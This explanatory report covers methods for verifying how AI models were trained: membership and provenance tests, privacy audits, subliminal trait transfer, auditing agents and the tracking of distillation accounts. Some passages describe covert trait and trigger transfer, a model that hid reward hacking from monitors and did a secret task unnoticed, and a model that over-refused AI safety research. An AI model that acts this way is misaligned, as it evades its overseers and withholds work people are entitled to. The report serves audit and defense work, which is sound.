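To find out how many times a set of exam questions must appear in the training data for the test to detect it, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, including several such sets. They couldn't detect sets that appeared only once, which had p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. Every set that appeared ten or more times had a p-value below $10^{-10}$. In a second experiment, detection became reliable at about four copies.

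They then tested four public models on eight benchmarks and found little sign of widespread contamination. The lowest p-value for an individual benchmark was 0.001, which is only borderline after correcting for about 30 tests. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same method to another group of public models, with a cutoff of 0.001, and flagged every model except one. Those models may have trained on the benchmarks, but the test also gives false alarms if the published order isn't random, for instance because similar questions are next to each other. Oren and colleagues had to exclude 14 of the 57 files in one benchmark because their test flagged models that could not have trained on them. A dataset's publisher can prevent such false alarms by shuffling the entries and announcing it.

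The test is much better at finding accidental violations than deliberate ones, because a developer that knows about it can shuffle the file before training. The test also wouldn't work for the leaked protocols if the developer trained on them as separate documents, because their original order would be lost.

### Tracing a model by the order of its training data

The developer's own shuffling can also leave traces. Language models remember recent training texts better than earlier ones, so the order of the training data has a faint effect on the finished model. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use this to test whether one model descends from another. (A palimpsest is a parchment that someone has scraped clean and reused, on which the older writing is still faintly visible.)

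Suppose a developer claims to have trained a model from scratch, but a verifier suspects that the developer started from a known model. The verifier needs a sample of the known model's training texts and the order in which that model trained on them. It measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each text, and divides this by the probability from an unrelated model to allow for texts that are easy to predict. It calculates the rank correlation between these ratios and the texts' positions in the training order. If the order was random and the suspect model is unrelated to the known model, any correlation is due to chance.

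The correlation in related models was usually between 0.001 and 0.1. Even a correlation as small as 0.01 gives a z-score of 10 over a million texts. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 29 models that other people had fine-tuned from Pythia models and 12 from OLMo models, two model families with public training data. The p-value was $10^{-8}$ or lower for 25 of the 29 Pythia descendants. The other four were all of the smallest size, and three had become much worse at predicting text. All 12 OLMo descendants had p-values below $10^{-4}$.

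The test also revealed an error in the documentation of one widely used Pythia model. The model was described as trained on a version of the Pile without duplicates, but its predictions matched the training order of the version with duplicates (p-value of $10^{-60}$). Nobody had set up this case as an experiment, so it is good evidence that a verifier could catch a developer that misreports its training data.

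The same method could link the jobs of a split training run when the verifier can only query the models. The main uncertainty is how long the trace survives further training. Kuditipudi and colleagues still detected it in a model trained on a further 2.3 trillion tokens, with a p-value below $10^{-4}$, but needed 256 million tokens of test text to do so. Each job in the ten-job example adds 4 trillion tokens, so linking even neighbouring jobs would go beyond what they tested.

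Researchers have also tried to identify a model from published text it generated, without querying it. One approach needed several hundred thousand tokens of text. Another worked with a few hundred tokens, but the verifier had to retrain copies of the original model on reshuffled data from the last part of its training.

A verifier also has to check that the training order is genuine. A company that wanted to accuse a rival falsely could query the rival's model, sort its own training texts by the results and claim it had trained on them in that order. A signed hash of the order, published before the rival's model existed, would rule this out. Many developers will not want to reveal their training data, so Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only one part of it, such as the Wikipedia articles.

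### Planting marks in documents

The owner of a dataset can prepare for a future test by marking the documents before anyone copies them. For example, the archive could add a random nine-digit identifier to each protocol. If it later suspects a model, it compares the model's loss on the real identifier with the loss on other identifiers that it could have chosen. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, show that the false-alarm rate of this test has a simple limit. If there are $N$ possible identifiers and the owner raises an alarm when the real one is among the $k$ with the lowest loss, then

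$$\text{false-alarm rate} \le \frac{k}{N}.$$

As in the ordering test, an unrelated model has no information about which identifier the owner picked, so raising an alarm when the real identifier is among the lowest ten of 10,000 gives a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1%.

A single identifier may leave too weak a trace to detect, but the archive can instead make a small change to each of many documents. Suppose it finds a sentence with two equally good wordings in each of 500 protocols and flips a coin to decide which wording to use. A model that was not trained on these protocols should assign the higher probability to the chosen wording about 250 times. If the tested model does so 290 times, the p-value is about 0.0002, even though each document alone provides very little evidence.

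A watermark works in a similar way. The owner uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into two lists, then uses words from one list slightly more often throughout the text. A model trained on enough of this text will also use those words more often. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected this bias with high confidence when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. But 5% of a frontier model's 40 trillion training tokens would be 2 trillion, far more than any archive of protocols contains. Watermarks therefore seem more useful for detecting fine-tuning on the archive. A model provider could also watermark its outputs to detect distillation, since a student model may be trained on little else.

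Marks can't help with documents that leaked before the owner marked them. A developer that suspects marks can also remove identifiers, delete hidden text or have another model paraphrase every document. Paraphrasing would erase most wording marks while keeping the hazardous information, so the absence of a mark is little evidence that a determined cheater complied. Exact copies keep their marks wherever they are posted, so a positive result shows that the developer trained on the text, but not whether it took the text from the archive or from someone else's website.

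### When a false-alarm rate is valid

Zhang and colleagues argue that most membership tests can't support an accusation, however well they perform in experiments. The false-alarm rate should be the probability that a test flags a model trained in the same way but without the suspect data. To measure it directly, the verifier would have to retrain the model many times without that data, which would cost far too much for a frontier model. The verifier also usually doesn't know the rest of the training data. Researchers instead estimate the rate by testing one model on other texts, and Zhang and colleagues find problems with each way of choosing those texts.

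The first is to use texts written after the model's training ended, as in the Wikipedia benchmark, but these differ from the suspect texts in topic and style. The second is to compare texts from just before and just after the end of training. This reduces the differences, but it works only for suspect texts from that short period. The developer may also have collected some sources much earlier than its stated cutoff date, so the test would look for texts the developer never collected.

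Dataset inference takes a third approach and compares published texts with unpublished ones of the same kind. Zhang and colleagues object that publication itself affects the rest of the training data. They imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter", because it trained on reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles. The laboratory archive could have the same problem. If people discussed the leaked protocols on public forums, a model that trained only on those discussions would predict the leaked protocols better than the secret ones. Dataset inference would then flag an innocent developer, even if the archive had chosen its held-out documents at random.

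The objection doesn't apply to a random choice that has no effect on what other people write, such as the order of questions in a file or a nine-digit code in a document's footer. Fan sites, by contrast, repeat a hero's name.

| Test | What the verifier compares | Is the false-alarm rate valid? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Membership inference on later texts | Suspect texts and newer ones | No |
| Dataset inference | Suspect texts and held-out ones | Only if the sets are alike and publication did not affect other training data |
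| Ordering test | The published order and random shuffles | Yes, if the publisher shuffled the dataset |
| Descent test | Training order and the suspect model's predictions | Yes, if the developer of the original model shuffled its data |
| Planted marks | The real mark and the alternatives | Yes, if the owner chose the mark at random and it does not influence other texts |

Zhang and colleagues also accept verbatim extraction as proof that a model was trained on a text. If a short, unrelated prompt makes a model produce several sentences of a restricted protocol word for word, chance is not a plausible explanation. The exact false-alarm rate is hard to calculate but clearly very low. Most training texts can't be extracted this way, so failing to extract a text doesn't clear the developer.

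Later methods try to provide better guarantees without requiring anyone to plan ahead. For example, *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) adds a step to existing tests that is meant to limit the share of false accusations among the flagged texts. But Zhang and colleagues' objection would still apply if the calibration texts differed from the suspect ones.

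This argument is persuasive for tests that would serve as proof in court. But a regulator often needs much less than proof, because it may only want to choose which developer's training records to inspect. Dataset inference seems good enough for that, particularly if the regulator first tries it on several models known not to have been trained on the leaked protocols. If public discussion of the protocols was misleading the test, it would probably flag those models too.

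### Auditing a privacy guarantee

Some rules limit how much a model may reveal about its training data, rather than what data the developer may use. A regulator might let hospitals train models on patient records if no patient's record has more than a small effect on the result. Differential privacy is the standard mathematical form of such a limit. Let $M(x)$ be the model that results from training on dataset $x$, and let $x'$ be the same dataset with one person's data added or removed. Training is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any set $S$ of possible results,

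$$\Pr[M(x) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') \in S] + \delta.$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Developers usually meet the limit by capping each example's influence on each training update and adding random noise. A proof then gives $\varepsilon$, but a programming error can invalidate the guarantee without causing any visible problem. No single output can reveal the breach, because the rule restricts probabilities.

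Auditors used to check differential privacy guarantees by training hundreds of models, some with a particular example and some without it. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) showed how to check them by training a single model.

1. The auditor prepares many test examples, called canaries, and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data.
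2. The developer trains the model on the included canaries and its other data.
3. The auditor scores each canary, for example by how much training reduced the loss on it. It guesses that the developer included the canaries with the highest scores and left out those with the lowest, and makes no guess about the rest.
4. The auditor counts how many guesses were right.

If $\delta$ is negligible, differential privacy limits the chance of a correct guess to $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. For $\varepsilon = 1$ this is 73%. Suppose a hospital claims $\varepsilon = 1$ and the auditor gets 90 of 100 guesses right. If the claim were true, the probability of doing this well would be at most about 3 in 100,000, so the auditor can reject the claim. With 95% confidence, the true $\varepsilon$ is at least 1.6. The false-alarm rate is valid because the auditor used coin flips to choose which canaries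 to include.

Steinke and colleagues used 5,000 canaries to test the method on a model that classifies small images. They compared the audit's lower bound on $\varepsilon$ with the value from the mathematical proof.

| $\varepsilon$ from the proof | Highest chance of a correct guess | Lower bound from the audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 0.7 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 1.8 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 3.5 |

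An audit this precise would catch only large breaches. If the law required $\varepsilon$ to be at most 2, the audit would catch a developer that trained with $\varepsilon = 8$ but miss one that trained with $\varepsilon = 4$, because it could only show that the second developer's $\varepsilon$ was at least 1.8.

These results also depended on the auditor being able to see the weights after every update and insert artificial canaries designed to be easy to detect. When the auditor could insert only real images and see only the finished model, the bounds were weaker, and adding more ordinary training data weakened them further. This is a serious limitation for language models, which train on vast amounts of other data. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) studies this harder case. It also describes a newer design that gives better estimates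 by having the auditor guess which canary from each group the developer used.

A dishonest developer could try to recognise the canaries and leave them out of the training data. The auditor's guesses would be no better than chance, and the model would appear perfectly private. Canaries that look like ordinary data are harder to recognise but tend to leave weaker traces. The auditor could make this cheating riskier by checking that the model had learned something from the included canaries, or by re-running a segment of training that should contain some of them.

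Finally, the auditor has to flip its coins before training begins, which is impossible for a model that already exists. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) proposes comparing data that the developer is known to have used with data that it is known not to have used, then correcting for differences between the two. This allows audits after a model's release, but the result is only as reliable as the correction.

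## Checking datasets and reward logs as a whole

If a developer lets the verifier read its training data, the verifier doesn't have to infer from the finished model what went into it. But a dataset can change a model in ways that no single item reveals. The clearest demonstration is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though they are unrelated to the trait.

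### How harmless data can change a model

Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the experiment and repeat it with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
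3. They fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining answers. The student never receives the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often names cats. An answer such as "412, 533, 654" could just as easily come from a model with no favourite animal, so someone who read all 10,000 answers would find nothing wrong. In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, the share of a student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

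Cloud and colleagues found the effect in several OpenAI models and in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Others have reproduced it in Qwen and in Google's Gemma 3, but Nief and colleagues did not find it in Llama 3.1. They consider it a fragile side effect of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

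In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) transferred more serious traits than favourite animals. They trained a teacher model to count letters, then fine-tuned a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27% to 60%. In another experiment, students trained on number sequences from a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. A rule against training a model for a certain skill or behaviour could therefore fail even if a filter removed every text about it.

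How much this matters depends on whether the teacher and student must start from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, another open model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that transfer requires the same starting weights, because only models that share them connect a trait to the same small shifts in their outputs.

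Tang, Anand and Paulo have since found exceptions (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026). They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model, and counted how often a student was more likely than any control to name the teacher's animal.

| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Typical increase among those students |
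| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 97% | 35 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Chance alone would rarely put more than about 5% of students above every control, so transfer between unrelated models is real, though usually weak. Tang and colleagues also observed this transfer without LoRA. Most of their models had only 160 million parameters, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training so long that the students got worse at predicting ordinary text. A verifier should still prioritize data from a model that shares a base with the model being trained, but it can't declare all other data safe.

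Such effects also occur by accident. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses its model Claude Mythos Preview, mentions a model that refused too many requests for help with AI safety research. The company traced this to an imbalance between existing datasets, which had made the model refuse prompts with certain stylistic features.

*Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor et al., 2025) shows that filters judging fine-tuning samples one at a time cannot catch every harmful dataset, because such a dataset can consist entirely of harmless samples. The verifier therefore has to examine the whole dataset, the model it produces, or both.

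### Comparing a dataset with a reference

Suppose a developer submits 10,000 number sequences, each with ten three-digit numbers, and says that an ordinary model wrote them. The verifier can have that model write another 10,000 sequences under the same conditions and compare how often each number appears. If number $i$ appears $a_i$ times in the developer's data and $b_i$ times in the reference, the statistic is

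$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(a_i-b_i)^2}{a_i+b_i}.$$

There are 900 three-digit numbers. If both datasets came from the same source and the numbers were independent, $\chi^2$ would be about 899, with a standard deviation of 42. If a hidden trait made each number typically 10% more or less common, a number that should appear 111 times might appear 122 times, a difference that chance could easily produce. But over all 900 numbers, $\chi^2$ would rise to about 1,400, or 12 standard deviations above normal. With only 500 sequences, the excess would be about 0.6 standard deviations, so the test needs a large dataset.

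The numbers within a sequence aren't independent, since a model may count upwards or repeat itself. The verifier can allow for this by pooling all the sequences, repeatedly dividing them at random into two groups, and seeing how large $\chi^2$ gets by chance.

Frequencies may carry only part of the trait. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with artificial ones that matched its number frequencies but had no other pattern. These sequences produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in three Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Other researchers had found that shuffling the numbers across all the answers removed most of the effect in larger models, so order seems to matter more there. To look for patterns in the order, the verifier could train a classifier on half of each dataset and test whether it can tell the other halves apart.

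*Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) warns that examining a training set in isolation will probably fail when someone has changed only which features occur together, and suggests comparing it with a small trusted dataset. Searching for unusual pairs of features also creates a multiple-testing problem. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, so a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value of about one in ten million for each pair.

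A large difference can have an innocent explanation, since a newer version of the model or slightly different instructions would also change the frequencies. The verifier can rule out such explanations only if the developer has recorded exactly how it produced the data. A test that identified the trait would be more useful, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a method that recovers a teacher's trait from the dataset by optimising a prompt. For data that people wrote, there is usually no model that could generate a reference, so the verifier would have to rely on comparable datasets from other developers.

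Cleaning the data is not a safe substitute for testing the model. Paraphrasing removed the effect in some studies, but *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that survived all 11 data-level defences tried. The paper recommends auditing the trained model as well.

### Testing the model before and after training

If the verifier has the model from before and after fine-tuning, it can ask both versions the same questions and compare the answers. The verifier doesn't need to know anything about the data, but it does need questions that bring out the change. General tests of ability are not enough. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026), covertly biased training data typically changed scores on three standard benchmarks by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

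Comparing a fine-tuned model only with the original can also mislead, since almost any fine-tuning changes a model somewhat. Dubiński and colleagues therefore trained a control student on the original model's answers to the same questions. Its letter-counting score stayed at 27%, so the improvement in the other students must have come from the teacher. A verifier could train a similar control for a small fine-tuning job, but doing so for a frontier model's main training run would be far too expensive.

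Some traits appear only under certain conditions. Nief and colleagues' student mentioned wolves in half its answers when the test began with the same standard instruction as the training data, but in 13% without that instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained a student on number sequences from a teacher that switched to French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. The student answered in French 23.5% of the time when the prompt contained a woman's name and never when it contained a man's. If a hidden behaviour appeared at that same 23.5% rate when its condition was met, but only one test prompt in 1,000 met the condition, the verifier would need about 9,800 prompts for a 90% chance of seeing it at least once.

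The verifier should also test for related traits and correct for the extra tests. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can acquire a similar trait, such as a preference for a different shade of the same colour, more strongly than the teacher's own.

### Comparing internal activations

A verifier with access to the weights can look for changes without guessing which questions to ask. Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes a text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 random web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning. They recorded the activations in a middle layer for the first five tokens and calculated the average difference at each position $j$:

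$$\bar\delta_j = \text{average over all texts of } \left(h_j^{\text{after}} - h_j^{\text{before}}\right).$$

Averaging cancels the differences specific to each text and leaves any change that affects all of them. The researchers then translated $\bar\delta_j$ into words that the model associates with it. They also added an enlarged copy of $\bar\delta_j$ to the model's activations while it answered ordinary questions. In this test, a model that had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences answered a request for a joke about a barista with text about a "cozy cat coffee".

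They gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what the fine-tuning had been for. With five further questions to the models, the agent identified the general purpose of 91% of the 33 fine-tuned models. An agent that could only question the models identified 39%, even with 50 questions. The first agent got most of the specific details right for only 30% of the models. All 33 models had an unusual purpose, so these figures don't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless model.

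The method works much less well on varied training data. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary web text, none of their agents could reliably identify even the general purpose of the training. Training a model broadly to be a good chatbot left little or no trace. This is a serious limitation for a verifier, because the main training of a frontier model is always varied. The method seems most useful for small fine-tuning jobs with a single purpose.

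*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a related approach that identifies an acquired trait from the changes LoRA made to the weights, also without needing the training data.

### Auditing agents that see both the data and the model

A model provider that lets customers fine-tune its models has the customer's dataset, the original model and the fine-tuned version. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave all three to an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4. The agent could read training examples, obtain a summary of the whole dataset, question both models, run a safety benchmark and write code. It then rated the fine-tuning job's risk from 0 to 10.

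In testing, the agent ran 20 independent audits on each of eight harmful and five harmless fine-tuning jobs. None of the harmful datasets contained an example that the provider's content filter would catch.

| Tools available to the agent | Detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate | At a 5% false-alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard safety benchmark | 19.4% | 29.4% |
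| Reading the dataset | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Reading, questions, and a benchmark the agent can adapt | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The dataset and the models are more useful together because the agent can use the data to decide what to test. Several of the harmful models misbehaved only when a prompt contained a certain phrase or used a code. The agent could find the phrase or learn the code from the training data, then use it to question the model. The summary of the whole dataset helped the agent find a small share of harmful examples among many ordinary ones. Summaries could also help with the laboratory dataset, since a list of everything the documents cover might reveal that together they complete the procedure.

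Subliminal learning had the lowest detection rate of the eight. The agent learned nothing useful from the numbers themselves, and when it did flag that job, it was often because it mistook the repeated instruction to give only numbers for an attempt to bypass the model's safeguards.

The 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it is based on one false alarm in 100 audits of only five harmless jobs. At a cutoff strict enough to avoid that alarm, the detection rate with all tools fell from 56.2% to 6.2%. Some high ratings of harmless jobs were also partly justified. For example, a model fine-tuned on Kashmiri texts sometimes stopped refusing harmful requests, although nobody had intended this.

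Repeating the audit made it more reliable. Egler and colleagues had ten agents investigate the same job, then had another agent read their reports and decide whether it was harmful. This detected 49% of harmful jobs without any false alarms, compared with 6% for a single agent, when the agents could only inspect the dataset and question the models. Models newer than Claude Sonnet 4 would probably do better, but a customer could also write training data to mislead the agent. Egler and colleagues tried to distract it and failed, though they think a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

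### Finding a forbidden input in reward logs

In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores each of the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Many models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they answer. If the grader sees this reasoning and marks it down when it looks suspicious, the model may learn to hide it rather than change its behaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* compares the chain of thought to private thinking that training should not punish. In a December 2025 revision of the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic (2025) added that it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought.

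A log that lists only each task, answer and score would look normal even if the grader had read the model's reasoning. In its April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let graders see the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (attempts at a task). The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office tasks, or a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The same error also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not explain in its account of the error how it discovered the problem.

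An audit could have found such an error with little effort if the log had recorded everything the grader received. If an error affects 8% of episodes, a random sample of 28 has a 90% chance of including an affected one. The auditor should sample each type of task separately, because a random sample of all episodes could easily miss an error confined to one rare type.

If the log doesn't record the grader's input, the auditor can rescore old episodes with the chain of thought removed. A score change larger than the grader's normal variation shows that the grader used the chain of thought. The test requires the original grading code, and it would miss a grader that received the chain of thought but didn't use it in scoring.

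With only the log, the auditor would have to look for a statistical link between reasoning and scores, comparing episodes with equally good answers because better reasoning also leads to better answers. Suppose affected graders lowered the score for suspicious reasoning by half a standard deviation. Within an affected area, about 50 episodes with suspicious reasoning and 50 without would give 80% power at a 5% false-alarm rate. If the auditor mixed all areas together, the 8% share would dilute the difference to 0.04 standard deviations, and each group would need about 7,700 episodes.

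Anthropic also runs AI monitors over its training episodes to check for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without properly doing the task. In a test, the monitors reliably detected about 90% of known examples. When Mythos Preview rewrote detected examples to make them less noticeable, with up to ten rounds of feedback from the monitor, about 40% no longer counted as severe. These monitors check for bad behaviour by the model, so an auditor would need a separate check on what the grader could see.

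Anthropic doesn't know how much the error affected Mythos Preview, but considers it plausible that the model became somewhat better at reasoning out of sight or keeping secrets. In one test, the model had to complete a secret task without a monitor noticing. It succeeded in 3.8% of cases with long chains of thought, compared with about 0% for earlier models. The error might have contributed, but Mythos Preview was also much more capable in general, and Opus 4.6 had the same error in its training. Separating these causes would require training a similar model without the error. Anthropic judged that the errors it had found in its processes posed no significant safety risk at this level of capability, but wrote that the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

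## Linking accounts whose separate use looks ordinary

Many model providers forbid customers to train rival models on the providers' outputs, but they usually can't inspect the datasets that customers build, because a customer who collects answers for distillation keeps them on its own computers. The provider sees only the requests, and a request to fix code looks the same whether the customer needs the code or wants a training example. Only the volume and pattern of requests can show the purpose, and a customer can disguise both by spreading the requests over thousands of accounts.

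### The distillation cases of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this to its model Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The accounts averaged about 690 exchanges each. The campaigns lasted from weeks to months, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. Over two months, 690 exchanges would be 11 or 12 a day.

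Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services that resell access from large pools of accounts. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic published a prompt similar to those it had seen, which tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Any analyst might write such a prompt, but it became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

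The evidence against each company was different. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic, and request metadata led Anthropic to specific researchers. Moonshot used several types of account and routes to Claude, which made its campaign harder to recognise as one operation, but the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's activity matched its public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

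Other US developers made similar complaints that month. In a letter to a House of Representatives committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of free-riding on American models and described networks of unauthorised resellers, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Just Security reported that Google's Threat Intelligence Group had documented attempts to extract the abilities of Google's Gemini models.

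In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had made nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts between April and June, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese companies and attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Either the traffic rose sharply after the first count, or Anthropic later linked many more exchanges to the same campaign.

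Anthropic gives enough detail about four of these operations to estimate how busy a typical account was.

| Operation | Requests or exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moonshot, forwarding its own customers' requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | 6 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | 13 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai), one part of its campaign | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | 280 |
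| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | 860 |

An office worker could easily send 13 requests a day, and a small software company's automated tools could send 860. A limit on each account's use would therefore have missed most of this activity unless it also blocked many ordinary customers.

Ruberry (2026) wrote in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that on 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* gives a more cautious account. OpenAI found 16,000 requests in July aimed at extracting its models' hidden reasoning, sent by over 4,000 users, or only about four requests each on average. OpenAI placed people associated with Moonshot at the core of the campaign, but wasn't sure whether all the users were a single actor or whether the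 attempts succeeded.

### What outsiders could confirm

The evidence linking these campaigns to particular companies comes almost entirely from the US developers' own records. Anthropic wrote that in some cases its industry partners had seen the same actors on their platforms. This corroboration is useful, but some of those partners may share Anthropic's commercial interest in stopping distillation.

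US security agencies supported the accusations in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies, including StepFun, which Anthropic had not accused in February. But some of the advisory's details make it weak confirmation. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. Its list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download and run without an account.

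Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, according to NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. In one of them, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University describe using about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help train an Alibaba model. The review is good independent evidence that Chinese developers widely use the outputs of American models, but it doesn't confirm who controlled the fraudulent accounts.

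The accused companies said little. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported the June accusation. In July, Moonshot denied that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation. It declined to comment on Anthropic's September account, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond outside business hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. China's Ministry of Commerce called the US agencies' allegations groundless and said distillation is a normal practice that American companies also use. Global Times, the state-run newspaper that carried this reply in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, added that the advisory offered no evidence.

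### Finding the accounts that belong together

Anthropic names the signals it used but gives no thresholds or error rates. But the general method is well known. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter worked it out in 1969 to match records that might describe the same person.

Suppose a provider has a million accounts and one operator secretly controls 5,000 of them. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, of which 12.5 million belong to this operator, so the odds that a random pair does are 1 to 40,000. When two accounts share a feature, such as a payment card, the provider multiplies these odds by

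$$\frac{\Pr(\text{shared feature} \mid \text{same operator})}{\Pr(\text{shared feature} \mid \text{unrelated accounts})}.$$

With some made-up but plausible frequencies, this gives the following odds.

| Shared feature | Pairs with the same operator | Unrelated pairs | Odds that the accounts belong together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block of network addresses | 30% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 133 |
| Opened in the same hour | 10% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 to 80 |
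| Both of these | 3% | 1 in 5 million | 3.75 to 1 |
| Payment card | 5% | 1 in 10 million | 12.5 to 1 |

A shared network alone is poor evidence that accounts have a common operator. If the accounts were also opened in the same hour, a common operator is likely, provided the two features are independent among honest customers, but often they aren't. If a company signs up 100 new employees on a Monday morning, all their accounts will share both features.

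False links can also add unrelated accounts to an operator's network. Suppose the provider links accounts only when they share a card, and one unrelated pair in 10 million shares one. There are about 5 billion pairs with one account in the operator's network and one outside it, so about 500 unrelated accounts would be added to the network. If the error rate rose above one in a million, the average account would have more than one false link, and chains of these links would start to join a large share of all customers into a single group. The provider can prevent this by requiring several separate links before it adds an account to a group.

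### Testing whether a group is coordinated

After linking the accounts, the provider groups their requests by content. A language model or similar program can convert each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A clustering program then groups the requests whose embeddings are close together.

The provider then compares the linked group with normal use. Suppose 4% of all accounts mainly ask the model to grade answers against a list of criteria, which is one of the things DeepSeek's accounts did. In a linked group of 300 accounts, the provider would expect 12 such accounts, with a standard deviation of 3.4. If it finds 30, the z-score is 5.3. None of the 30 would be suspicious individually, because about 40,000 accounts do the same. But colleagues at one company also tend to do similar work, so other linked groups are a fairer comparison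 than randomly chosen accounts. A provider that scans thousands of groups also has to correct for multiple testing.

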